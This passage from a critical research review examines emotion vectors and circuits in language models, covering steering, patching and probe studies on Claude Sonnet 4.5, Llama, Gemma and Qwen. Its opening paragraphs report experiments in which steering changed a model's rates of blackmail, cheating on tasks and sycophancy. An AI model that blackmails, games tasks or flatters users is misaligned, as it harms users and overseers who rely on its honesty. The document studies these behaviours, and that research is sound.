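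These effects resemble human behaviour, since rage can make people too impulsive to carry out a plan and nerves can hold them back. But these explanations came after the results. If adding the "nervous" vector had increased blackmail, one could just as easily have said that anxious people do rash things. Writing down predictions for each vector before steering would give a fairer test of the claim that the model behaves like a person with that emotion.

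Adding or subtracting a vector can also reduce one problem while worsening another. Sofroniew and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy, while subtracting it reduced sycophancy but made the responses harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also increased harshness, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

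In one prompt, a user is convinced that their paintings predict disasters. Without steering, the model suggested coincidence and selective memory. When steered toward "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it told the user to stop fearing this gift and paint happier scenes. Steering toward "calm", which reduced both blackmail and cheating, also made the model less willing to correct a user. This counts against the idea that the "calm" direction only represents good conduct.

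### What the experiments establish

Sofroniew and colleagues call their findings "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on that of people with an emotion and mediated by abstract representations of emotion concepts. They expect blackmail and reward hacking to involve many interacting parts of the model, and do not claim that these representations are the only cause. They also do not think emotions have a special status, since the same method could produce vectors for hunger or soreness.

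*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with emotion in biological systems and finds only partial support for the term "emotion". The vectors modulate the model's output, but they don't produce the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that accompany emotion in animals. The paper also notes that human emotions have variable neural signatures, while the vectors in Claude are consistent. These objections seem to weaken the case for the term "emotion" more than the claim that the vectors influence decisions.

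The word "mediated" needs more support. It implies that the situation activates the vector, which then changes the decision. The experiments provide good evidence for each step, since the vectors activate in suitable situations and steering with them changes behaviour. But the steering tests add or subtract an amount the researchers chose. They do not set the vector to the value it would have in a neutral version of the same scenario and measure how much of the scenario's effect remains. The seven-minute deadline could therefore activate "desperate" but lead to blackmail mainly by another route.

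A defender of the cue view could also argue that steering with a vector is much like inserting the word, because the vectors raise the logits of emotion words. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related proposal by Sun and colleagues, who found that steering Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models along an arousal direction affected how often the models refused requests and how sycophantic they were. Sun and colleagues propose "lexical mediation" as the reason. Words typical of refusals tend to have low arousal and negative valence, so steering towards or away from that region changes how likely the model is to produce them.

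This is a plausible account of refusals, which often begin with a stock phrase. It explains choices between A and B less well, because neither letter is an emotion word and the researchers steered only on the descriptions of the activities. A higher logit for "urgent" also doesn't easily explain why a model would write a formula for evenly spaced lists. The evidence from Sonnet 4.5 therefore suggests that emotion vectors can change decisions in ways that a cue tied to particular words does not easily explain. It is still unclear how much of a decision they account for without steering.

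Anthropic studied its own model, designed most of the tests and interpreted the results. Because Sonnet 4.5's weights are not public, few others could have done this work, and outsiders cannot rerun it or try other controls. They can only apply the method to models with public weights.

### Replications on open models

The arrangement of the vectors seems to be the easiest part to reproduce. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used nine stories per emotion and two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main direction of variation correlated with human valence ratings at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 in Claude. The Apertus and Gemma values are the best over all layers and two sets of stories, so the comparison slightly favors them.

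The match was weaker for arousal and depended on which model had written the stories. The correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with stories by Gemma, but was at most 0.21 in either model with stories by Apertus. The correlation of 0.66 for Claude may therefore partly reflect how Claude writes.

van der Ben and colleagues also found valence at different depths. In Apertus, the correlation was close to zero in the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it peaked early and then dropped, falling to near zero by layer 18 of 42 with one set of stories. The overall arrangement of Gemma's vectors barely changed at that point, so the model had probably kept the information about valence without it being the main direction of variation. A researcher who looked only two-thirds of the way through, as in most of the Claude analyses, could easily miss it.

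*Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), a replication by a marketing firm, found a similar result in a larger model: a valence direction explained 32% to 39% of the variance in a compressed version of Gemma4-31B. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-2-27B before any assistant training but, like the work of van der Ben and colleagues, does not examine steering or behaviour. Such studies can show that other models have similar vectors, but the results with static word vectors are a reason not to conclude much more from them.

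Steering is a harder test, and in the one replication of the preference experiment it had the opposite effect from the one expected. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the extraction at full scale on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again with 205,200 stories. The correlations with preference were almost the same as in Claude, at −0.71 for "hostile" and 0.70 for "content". But adding "content" lowered the Elo scores of the steered activities by an average of 4.6 points, and adding "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only three of 35 vectors moved preferences in the predicted direction, and the correlation that had been 0.85 in Claude was −0.962 in Llama.

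Hong takes the size of this correlation as confirmation that the vectors have a strong causal structure. That seems too favourable, because a correlation can be almost perfect even when every effect is tiny. Hong also steered with the 35 vectors that correlated most strongly with preference. Most of these probably lie at one extreme or the other, so a small but consistent difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions could produce a high correlation. The narrower spread of Elo scores in Llama does not explain the small effects, because by Hong's figures the spread is 3.6 times narrower than in Claude, while the effects are at least 46 times smaller.

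Hong attributes the reversed sign to Llama's safety training, which would make the model reject unsafe activities even more firmly when steered towards a positive emotion, lowering the average. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong's shorter account of the same project, reports that an earlier version with 30 emotions and far fewer stories found a positive correlation of 0.868 in the same Llama model, and that all ten of the effects it checked had the expected sign. The model's safety training was the same both times, so it cannot explain the reversal by itself.

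The choice of layer may matter more. Hong steered only at layer 21 of 32, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered at several middle layers and found little effect elsewhere. If Llama also processes the emotion of each option in its middle layers, a change at layer 21 could come too late to have much influence. Hong notes that steering at one layer may have affected the size of the results. Repeating the full-scale experiment at each layer, with random vectors of the same length for comparison, would show whether Llama really reverses the effect or the steering missed the layers that matter.

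## The view that the influence is spread over many components

The word "pain" could change a model's choice even if no single part of the model contributes much to the change. If 500 heads and neurons each raised the margin for the painless option by 0.004 logits, together they would raise it by 2 logits, enough to take the probability of that option from 50% to 88%. Removing any one of them would lower this probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would probably find nothing.

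The cue view and the representation view differ on whether the model responds to a familiar word or to an emotion concept. The view that the influence is spread out is compatible with either, because it concerns how many components carry the response. It conflicts only with the claim that one site or one vector accounts for most of the effect.

If the influence is spread over many components, patching larger and larger groups of them should move the margin further until one group produces the whole shift. Small effects from single components are not enough to support this view, because backup components or a search in the wrong layers could also produce them.

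### Pain and pleasure in the first 16 layers of Gemma

After checking that pain and pleasure both changed Gemma-2-9B-it's answers in the points game, Bianco and Shiller looked for their influence inside the model. Their templates pair each of ten numerical ratings and eight verbal labels with pain or pleasure, which makes 36 prompts. They recorded activations in the first 16 of the model's 42 layers (layers 0 to 15), at four places in each layer: the residual stream entering it, the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream leaving it.

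The perfect scores of the pain and pleasure probes were to be expected. Each activation in the residual stream has 3,584 numbers, far more than there were prompts. With that many numbers, a linear classifier fitted and scored on the same prompts can almost always separate them by label, even if the labels are random.

Bianco and Shiller also fitted linear models to predict the intensity of the pain or pleasure. At the final token, the best models used attention outputs and explained 80% of the variance in numerical ratings for pain and 83% for pleasure. For verbal labels, the rank correlation between predicted and actual intensity peaked at 0.74 for pain, in layers 1 to 3, and at 0.86 for pleasure, in layer 9. They suggest that early layers pick up the order of adjectives such as "mild" and "excruciating", while later layers represent numerical intensity better. These fits have the same weakness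 as the perfect score, and with only eight labels, a change from 0.71 to 0.74 is the smallest possible improvement.

To test whether the model uses this information, Bianco and Shiller subtracted the mean activation on pain prompts from the mean on pleasure prompts and scaled the result to length 1. They then added multiples of this direction to the final token's residual stream. Before steering, the margin for 2 over 3 was 1.25, which gives 2 a probability of 78% when only these two answers are considered. Adding 200 units at layer 15 raised the margin by 0.94 and the probability to 90%. Subtracting 200 lowered the margin by 1.56 and the probability to 42%. Strengths between −2 and 2 had no measurable effect.

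For comparison, they steered along the output direction, which is the difference between the output matrix's columns for "2" and "3". The margin rose by 49.8 at +200 and fell by 59.2 at −200, so the steering code evidently worked. The pleasure-minus-pain direction was much less effective, and its effect varied by layer:

| Layer | Towards pleasure (+200) | Towards pain (−200) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.13 | −1.50 |
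| 11 | +0.81 | −1.31 |
| 12 | +0.63 | −0.88 |
| 13 | −0.69 | +0.56 |
| 14 | +1.19 | −1.03 |
| 15 | +0.94 | −1.56 |

At layer 13, the effect reversed. The largest effects, +2.00 and −2.19, came from steering the attention output of layer 14.

Tests of necessity found only small effects. Replacing the final token's whole state at layer 15 with the average state from pleasure or pain prompts left the margin at 1.25, and removing only the part along the pleasure-minus-pain direction lowered it to 1.125. Replacing the outputs of all 16 attention heads in layer 14 with their pleasure averages, rather than their pain averages, changed the margin by 0.188. The change was 0.063 when only head 2 or only head 3 was replaced, and zero for head 0 or head 1.

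Bianco and Shiller conclude that the influence is spread over several partly redundant components and does not depend on a single "valence unit". This may well be true, but their results have several other possible explanations.

### Other explanations for the small effects

One is that they stopped too early in the network. They describe layers 14 and 15 as late, but these are less than 40% of the way through the model, and the 26 layers after them can still read the pain clause from its original position. Replacing the final token's state at layer 15 might therefore change nothing, even if a single head in layer 25 carried the whole influence. In the four models that Abdelsalam and colleagues studied, patching the final position had its largest effect around layers 23 to 26.

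The closest available comparison is with Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from the same family. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* found that the arrangement of its emotion vectors settles between layers 22 and 26 of 46. Before that point, the arrangement was similar to the one in the model's table of token vectors, before any layer had run. The same relative depth in the 9B model would be around layers 20 to 24, but depth can vary a lot between models, as van der Ben and colleagues found for valence.

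The comparison between pain and pleasure also gives patching little difference to detect. With numerical ratings, Gemma nearly always chose 2 for both, so replacing one state with the other would barely change the choice even if that state carried the entire decision. A neutral version of the same prompt, on which Gemma chooses 3, would be a much better donor. On the verbal prompts, Gemma chose 2 for pain and 3 for pleasure, but averaging over both formats would shrink that difference. Bianco and Shiller acknowledge that they did not match donors by intensity and template, and that this could explain the null result.

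Pain always comes with option 3, so the steering direction, like the probes, might reflect which digit the extra clause mentioned. The signs of the steering effects fit this explanation better than avoidance of pain. If the direction represented "option 3 hurts", strengthening it on a pain prompt should push the model further towards 2. At every layer in the table except 13, steering towards pain instead pushed the model towards 3, as one would expect if the direction represented "the clause was about 3".

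The probe results may also partly reflect the digits. The correlation between the projection onto the pleasure-minus-pain direction and the digit logits peaked at 0.985, one token before the end of the prompt. Bianco and Shiller point out that this token is often the "3" in "1, 2, or 3." They propose changing the order of the digits or replacing them with neutral symbols. Attaching each feeling to both options equally often would also separate the feeling from the digit.

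The steering effects are also small enough that a random direction might match them. In 3,584 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about ±0.017 with any other direction, so a random vector of length 200 would contain about 3.3 units of the output direction. Near zero, each of those units moved the margin by 0.41, so the random vector would typically move it by about 1.4 logits, up or down. This rough estimate counts only the overlap with the output direction, but most of the effects in the table are no larger. Bianco and Shiller report no test with random directions.

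Chance overlap could also explain the reversal at layer 13. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the representation rotates between layers. This is plausible in general, since van der Ben and colleagues found no consistent valence axis across layers in their two models. However, Bianco and Shiller computed a new direction at each layer, so the direction should have rotated along with the representation.

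A layer adds its attention output to the residual stream, so adding a vector to that output is the same as adding it to the stream at that point. The stronger effect at layer 14's attention output therefore shows that the direction computed from attention outputs moves the margin further than the one computed from the stream. It doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction, so it isn't good evidence that attention carries the influence either.

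Bianco and Shiller worry that a steering strength of 200 may produce off-distribution activations. If the 9B model's activations are about as long as those in Gemma-2-27B, which average 3,300 at layer 12, then 200 is about 6% of their length, close to the 5% at which Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards blackmail. Bianco and Shiller recommend measuring strength against the natural variation in activations, but they do not report the gap between pain and pleasure prompts along the direction. Steering head 2 of layer 14 also showed a sign of disruption, as the probability of "2" tended to rise relative to "3" but fall relative to the whole vocabulary, so some of the probability went to tokens that were neither answer.

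### Effects the size of a rounding step

Some of the smallest effects may be rounding errors. Bianco and Shiller do not report this; it is an inference from their tables. Every margin in those tables except 0.21875 is a multiple of 0.0625, allowing for the rounding of the printed figures.

This pattern would appear if the model ran in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing only two or three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so if the logits for "2" and "3" were in this range, the margin could not change by a smaller amount. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* also ran Gemma in bfloat16, because the other common 16-bit format produced invalid values.

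The effects of heads 2 and 3, at 0.063 each, would then be a single rounding step, and the ablation effect of 0.125 at layer 15 would be two. Another comparison suggests that the noise might be as large as two steps. Replacing layer 14's whole attention output should have nearly the same effect as replacing the outputs of all 16 heads, but the difference between pleasure and pain was 0.063 in the first case and 0.188 in the second. Replacing heads 1 to 3 together made no difference, although heads 2 and 3 had each seemed to matter alone.

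Rounding may also explain why small steering strengths appeared to have no effect. If the response is linear and 200 units raise the margin by 0.94, then 2 units raise it by 0.009. That is about a seventh of a rounding step, so rounding could hide the change.

The number of prompts behind these results is unclear. An average over dozens of prompts would usually not be an exact multiple of 0.0625, and in the tests at layer 15, the lowest and highest margins both equaled the mean. Some of the figures may therefore come from one prompt, or from a few that gave the same margin. Bianco and Shiller acknowledge that several of the patching and ablation tests used small sets of prompts and lacked confidence intervals.

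The baseline margin is also hard to reconcile with the model's behaviour. With a margin of 1.25, Gemma should choose 3 about 22% of the time, but it did so in only 2 of 897 valid answers to pain prompts. If the token before the last is the "3" in "1, 2, or 3.", the prompts for the internal tests ended at the full stop, without the marker that normally opens the model's turn. In that case, the internal tests may have used a slightly different task from the behavioural one.

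Only four of the 16 heads in layer 14 have individual results, so any of the other 12 could have carried most of the influence at that layer. The results are compatible with influence spread over many components, but they would probably have been much the same if one later head had carried most of it. Bianco and Shiller accept that their evidence is not fully diagnostic and may not apply to other models, larger models or more natural settings. They suggest larger sets of prompts, a wider search over layers and positions, and tests that remove all heads except one. Running the model in 32-bit precision would be a simple addition.

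### Circuits for emotional tone

Research on emotional writing gives better evidence about how many components carry an emotion signal. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the neurons and attention heads that give its replies an emotional tone. They wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events, such as a manager praising or rejecting a report, without using emotion words. The model replied to each description in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, following a system prompt such as "Always reply in anger."

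For each description, they took the six activations at the last token of the prompt and subtracted their mean. Averaging the results over all descriptions gave one direction $v_e$ for each emotion at each layer. They then scored every neuron by how much it added along this direction:

$$c_j = g_j\,(w_j \cdot v_e)$$

Here $g_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$, and $w_j$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream per unit of activity. A neuron scores highly if it is active and pushes the stream towards the emotion. This formula does not work for attention heads, so Wang and colleagues set each head's output to zero and measured how far the projection onto $v_e$ fell.

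In tests on 480 new descriptions, removing the two to four highest-ranked neurons in each layer sharply lowered the total projection, and removing more had little further effect. Boosting a few of the top neurons raised the projection even without an emotional instruction. Attention heads showed the same pattern, while changing randomly chosen neurons or heads had little effect.

Wang and colleagues built a circuit for each emotion from 560 components, an average of ten for each of the model's 28 attention parts and 28 MLPs. Each part contributed a minimum number, and the rest came from the parts where a small push moved the final state furthest towards the emotion. They then removed the emotional instruction and increased the activity of each component in the circuit by the amount that the emotion normally added. GPT-4o-mini classified 99.65% of the replies as having the intended tone, compared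 with 91.22% when they steered with the emotion directions in layers 11 to 20. For surprise, the rates were 100% and 67.71%.

These circuits use about 0.2% of the model's neurons and heads, including some from every layer. The neurons in circuits for different emotions overlapped by only 5.6% on average, but the circuits shared 45% of their heads. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar division in models that also process images. Heads that gather emotional information specialise in groups of emotions, while heads further downstream serve all of them.

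The ablation results are partly circular. Wang and colleagues chose the neurons that add the most along $v_e$, then measured the effect of removing them by the projection onto $v_e$, which is almost bound to fall at any given layer. Testing on new descriptions guards against choosing neurons that matter only for particular texts, but it does not remove this circularity. A more convincing test would remove the circuit while the model follows the instruction to reply in anger, and check whether the reply still sounds angry.

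*Do LLMs “Feel”?* argues in a conference summary that because the input texts contain no emotion words, any differences between the activations must come from the emotion mechanism. But the system prompt names the emotion, and that word is the only difference between the six versions of each prompt. The directions could therefore represent an instruction to use a certain tone, or a trace of the word "anger", as well as a more general concept of anger.

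### A longer tail in a second model

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and report the same pattern, with a few neurons dominating, but their figures suggest a more spread-out signal. The table shows the drop in emotion score, averaged over the six emotions, when they removed neurons from every layer.

| Neurons removed per layer | Top-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
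| 2 | 143 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 298 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 472 | 3.1 |
| 128 | 632 | 9.8 |
| 512 | 807 | 41.7 |

The top two neurons per layer account for only 18% of the drop in score that the top 512 produce, with a range of 10% to 24% across individual emotions. Each fourfold increase in the number of neurons lowers the score by a further 155 to 175, with no sign of levelling off. The top neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but a circuit limited to a few of them would omit most of the signal. Steady growth like this is expected if the influence is spread over many components, although the result concerns the projection onto an emotion direction and not a choice.

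The ranking of heads was less successful. Removing the top-ranked head in each layer lowered the score by 107 on average, while removing a random head from each layer lowered it by 129. The top-ranked heads did better when Wang and colleagues boosted one per layer, which raised the score by between 17 and 112, compared with about 1 for random heads.

Controlling the tone of Qwen's replies was also harder. Steering with emotion directions worked in over 92% of cases for happiness and surprise but in fewer than 5% for each of the other four emotions. Boosting the circuits at double strength worked in 66% of cases overall, ranging from 18% for anger to 100% for disgust. Wang and colleagues say safety training made Qwen harder to steer. Another possibility is that the circuits leave out too much of the signal, which would fit the long tail in the table.

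None of these experiments tested decisions. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to judge the style of each reply, not whether its content was positive or negative. A model can sound frightened and still recommend the same option it otherwise would. Researchers could test these components in the points game by removing the fear circuit on pain prompts and checking whether the model chooses 3 more often.

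### How one direction can summarise many components

A spread-out influence and an influential emotion vector may be two descriptions of the same computation. The vector at a given layer comes from subtracting one mean activation from another, and each activation is a sum of what earlier heads and MLPs added. If the prompts end in the same token, its original vector cancels out, which leaves

$$v = \sum_c \Delta_c$$

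where $\Delta_c$ is how much more component $c$ adds on emotional prompts than on neutral ones, on average. Each component's share of the vector is then

$$s_c = \frac{\Delta_c \cdot v}{v \cdot v}$$

and the shares add up to 1. (Negative shares are possible, since some components may push the other way.)

Suppose 200 neurons each contribute 0.5% of a signal. Removing one of them leaves 99.5% of the signal, so testing neurons separately would correctly suggest that the influence is spread out. Directional ablation after the last of these neurons would remove all their contributions at once, and would also correctly suggest that the influence depends on a single variable.

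The influence can also spread out after the vector, because many later components can respond to one direction. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026), a study of refusals, found that reproducing 85% of the effect of adding one vector took about 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma 2 2B. The large steering effects that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude are therefore consistent with a spread-out computation.

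However, the difference in mean activation between any two sets of prompts can be divided among components in this way. Subtracting the mean on prompts about Tuesday from the mean on prompts about paper would also give a vector with a share for every component, but that would not show that later layers use the vector as one quantity. An emotion vector is more than a convenient summary only if the components that write to it affect the choice mainly through their combined projection onto it.

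A group patch can test this view. Suppose a researcher copies the outputs of 200 components from the pain run into the neutral run, and the margin rises by 1. She then repeats the patch while holding the projection onto the emotion vector at its value from the neutral run in all later layers. If the margin still rises by 0.9, the components mostly influence the choice by other routes, and the vector is little more than an average of what they do. If it rises by only 0.1, most of their influence passes through the vector, even though no single component matters much. Intermediate results seem quite likely and would show how much of the group's influence each view explains.

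## Does the effect follow the word or the meaning?

The influence of a painful option could come from the word "pain" or from the event the prompt describes, whether one vector or 200 neurons carry it. The word and the event usually occur together. Researchers have tried to separate them by keeping the emotion words fixed while changing what the text means, or by removing the emotion words and letting the situation imply the feeling. Most of these tests examine how a model represents or names an emotion, and few involve a choice between options. This limits what they can show about the cue view, which is about what influences the choice.

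### Same words, different meaning

Sofroniew and colleagues ran several tests of the first kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using emotion vectors they had computed from stories. In one prompt, a cheerful user has taken 1000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, says the pain is all gone, and asks for help getting more. A second prompt is identical except that the dose is 8000 mg, which is life-threatening. The early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that differs. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the gap was widest at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

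The words "great" and "pain" appear in both prompts, and the user is equally pleased in both, so neither the words nor the user's mood can explain the gap. A learned cue for "8000mg of Tylenol", a phrase that probably appears in overdose warnings, could still explain it under the cue view. But that cue would have to combine a number, a unit and a drug name, which would make it hard to distinguish from a concept of a dangerous dose.

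The evidence from negation is more mixed. In the early layers, an emotion's vector was about equally active at the emotion word whether the user wrote about feeling that emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, its activation had fallen to near zero when the emotion was negated but stayed high when it was not. A researcher who recorded only the early layers would therefore find support for the cue view, even though the late layers provide evidence against it.

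In another pair of prompts, a user writes that things have been really "hard" or really "good" in a ten-year marriage, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the early layers, the "happy" vector differed between the prompts at "hard" and "good" but hardly at all in the shared text. In the late layers, a small difference remained through the description of the party, and it was large again at the colon before the reply. Zhang and Zhong (2025) similarly report in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* that emotion signals remain detectable after hundreds of tokens.

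In 2023, Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at commas. This is better evidence that a model uses what it stores on neutral tokens, because it was an intervention. However, it covered positive and negative tone rather than specific emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 scenarios in which one sentence gives two people different emotions and the next mentions both people again. When the second sentence mentioned a person, the vector for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The points game similarly requires the model to connect the pain with option 3 and not with option 2. But the first sentence of each scenario named both emotions, so the model may have done little more than retrieve the right word.

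The remaining test used eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, as when someone has put a whole retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and measured the emotion vectors on them. Readings at the colon before the reply correlated with those on the reply at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The readings at the colon therefore seem to reflect an emotion that the model has prepared for its answer.

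Eight prompts is a small sample, and the higher correlation may have a less interesting explanation. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight. If the correlation pools all the emotion vectors, then any vector that is usually high or usually low when the assistant speaks would raise it, even if the values at the colon carried no information about how one reply differs from another. Subtracting each vector's average over the prompts before computing the correlation would remove this effect.

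All of these results come from measuring the model's activations without changing them. They show that the vectors follow the meaning of the text in later layers, but they don't show that the reply depends on this. To test that, a researcher could take the projection onto "terrified" from the 8000 mg run, insert it into the 1000 mg run, and check whether the model becomes less willing to help the user get more.

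### Stories without emotion words

Keeman (2026) used the second method in *Whether, Not Which*. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes that each evoke one of eight emotions without naming it or describing anyone's inner state. One about grief describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, and a man's photo beside a small urn. Each emotion has 12 vignettes on three topics, which for grief are a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. The study also uses 96 neutral texts on the same topics and, for comparison, 80 crowdsourced texts that contain words such as "devastated" or "furious".

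Keeman ran these texts through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Keeman prompted the models to name the emotion and applied the probes to the activations at the colon before the answer. The probes' scores are AUROC values, which for two classes give the probability that a probe ranks a random emotional text above a random neutral one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

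On the vignettes, probes that classified text as emotional or neutral scored at least 0.999 in every model, and reached their highest scores in the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Identifying which of the eight emotions was present was harder without keywords. The last two columns of the table give the scores of probes that Keeman trained on one set and tested on the other.

| Model | With keywords | Without | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with |
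|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

Keeman concludes that models have two separable mechanisms. "Affect reception" detects that a text is emotionally significant, even without keywords. "Emotion categorization" identifies which emotion it is and works better when keywords are present. Keeman also concludes that the results falsify the idea that emotion circuits only detect keywords.

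The second conclusion is sound if "keywords" means words that name or directly describe a feeling. It is less secure if keywords include strong clues such as "urn", which a model could learn to associate with grief without understanding the scene. Keeman's check for leftover cues would not catch these, because it counted matches against short lists of emotion words and positive or negative words. A classifier trained on every word in the vignettes would be a harder baseline, since averages of static word vectors did fairly well on stories that avoided naming their emotion. The very early ceiling also looks more like a response to vocabulary than to a whole situation, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 the difference between a safe and a dangerous dose appeared only in later layers.

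Keeman also tested whether the emotional vignettes stood out simply because they were more vivid than the neutral texts, by writing 24 detailed but unemotional descriptions of things like watchmaking and tidal flats. The probe in Llama-3.2-1B gave these an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, and none exceeded 0.34. This rules out vividness fairly convincingly. But Keeman deliberately kept human stakes, urgency and danger out of the descriptions, so the probe could be detecting that something important is happening to a person, with or without an emotion.

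The case for two mechanisms seems weaker. Sorting texts into two groups is easier than sorting them into eight, so a single, slightly noisy emotion signal could also give a perfect score on the first task and 0.98 on the second. The two sets of texts differ in author and style as well as keywords, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the missing keywords. Keeman interprets the better transfer from vignettes to keyword-rich texts as a sign that the vignettes produce a purer signal, but it could also mean that texts with keywords are easier for any probe.

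Keeman also switched off the attention part of one layer at a time and called a layer critical if accuracy fell by more than 20%. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, one of the 16 layers was critical for texts with keywords and 12 were critical for the vignettes (13 in another passage of the paper). Switching off layer 9 alone reduced accuracy by 52.5% on the texts with keywords and by 91.7% on the vignettes. In Gemma-2-9B, no layer was critical for either set.

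A small model may therefore use a keyword to reach the answer directly, but need many layers to work it out from an implied emotion. If so, the cue view and the representation view could each be right about the same model on different prompts. However, the vignettes are also harder, and a model that barely gets an answer right is more likely to get it wrong after any kind of damage.

### What a patch carries from one text to another

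To find out what the two sets share, Keeman patched activations from texts with keywords into runs on the vignettes, again at the colon before the answer. The results at the best layer were the same in all three models that Keeman reports. The patch succeeded in 87.5% of cases when both texts expressed the same emotion, and in all 17 pairs (95% confidence interval 82% to 100%) when they expressed different emotions, such as rage patched into grief.

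Keeman argues that the patch must carry a signal common to rage and grief, that the text is emotionally important. If it carried a particular emotion, rage should interfere with recognising grief, and patches between texts with the same emotion should work best, but same-emotion patches did not work best. In Keeman's account, the signal gives the model a boost that lets it identify the particular emotion from the vignette itself.

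This argument holds only if "success" means that the model correctly named the vignette's emotion. But Keeman defines success as a shift of the prediction towards the source's emotion. By that definition, success with rage patched into grief means that the model moved towards rage, so the patch carried the particular emotion, which contradicts the conclusion. Listing the labels the model gave for the 17 pairs would settle the question.

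There are also too few pairs to support the comparison. Only eight pairs shared an emotion, so 87.5% is seven out of eight, and the whole contrast within a model comes from one failure among 25 pairs. A random failure would fall on a same-emotion pair 32% of the time. Finding the pattern in three models adds little evidence if the same pair failed in each. None of the reported conditions used a neutral source text, the natural control for a salience signal. If a patch from a text about vineyards worked as well as one from a text about rage, the effect would not depend on emotional importance.

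Other evidence suggests that such patches do carry the particular emotion. Keeman took the prompt format from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025). In that paper, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues patched activations between texts with different emotions in ten models and counted how often the model's answer changed to the source text's emotion. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching the residual stream at the last token had no effect in the early layers, but from layer 10 onwards it often changed the answer to the source's emotion.

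Patching the whole final state was guaranteed to succeed in the last layers, so the results from patching single components are more informative. Patching only the attention outputs worked in layers 9 to 11 but not in the last layers, and patching the MLP outputs showed a similar peak slightly later. Tak and colleagues found the same pattern in the middle layers of the other models. They suggest that attention in these layers collects emotional information from the rest of the text. In the 1B model, layer 9 was also the first layer in which the last token attended strongly to the text's emotional words.

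Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, copied much less. They used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into features, to find the features that mainly affect the logit of one emotion label, about three per layer for each emotion. Copying one emotion's features into texts about another could change the answer to the source's emotion, which a general signal of importance would not do, and this happened more often in later layers.

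Shu and colleagues also found that fear depended on a few strong features, while disgust depended on a larger number of weaker ones that often became active together with those for anger. A study that uses only fear might therefore find a more compact mechanism than one that uses disgust, even in the same model.

In all three studies, the model was about to name an emotion. An activation that carries "grief" at that point may represent the grief in the story or only the answer "grief" that the model is preparing. The vignettes contain no emotion words, but the model still has to answer with one. In the points game, the model prepares a digit instead, so it may not compute the same emotion category.

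### Changing the judgement behind an emotion

Tak and colleagues also intervened on appraisals, which in psychology are the judgements of a situation that give rise to an emotion, such as how pleasant it is or who is responsible for it. People who lose a job may feel angry if they blame their manager and guilty if they blame themselves. The texts came from a collection in which people described events from their own lives, named the emotion they felt, and rated 23 appraisals.

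For each appraisal $a$, the researchers fitted a vector $v_a$ that predicts its rating from the activations. These vectors overlap, because unpleasant events are often also someone else's fault. They therefore kept only the part of each vector that the others cannot reproduce:

$$z_a = (I - P_{-a})\,v_a$$

Here $P_{-a}$ projects onto the span of the other appraisal vectors. The researchers scaled $z_a$ to length 1 and added multiples of it to the residual stream in layer 9 of Llama-3.2-1B.

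Increasing "other-agency", the judgement that someone else was responsible, made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Increasing pleasantness led to more answers of "joy" and "pride", while decreasing it led to more of "sadness", "guilt" and "anger". The same changes produced no psychologically sensible pattern in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones. The results of changing both appraisals together are hard to use because the main text reports more pride, while the figure caption reports more joy.

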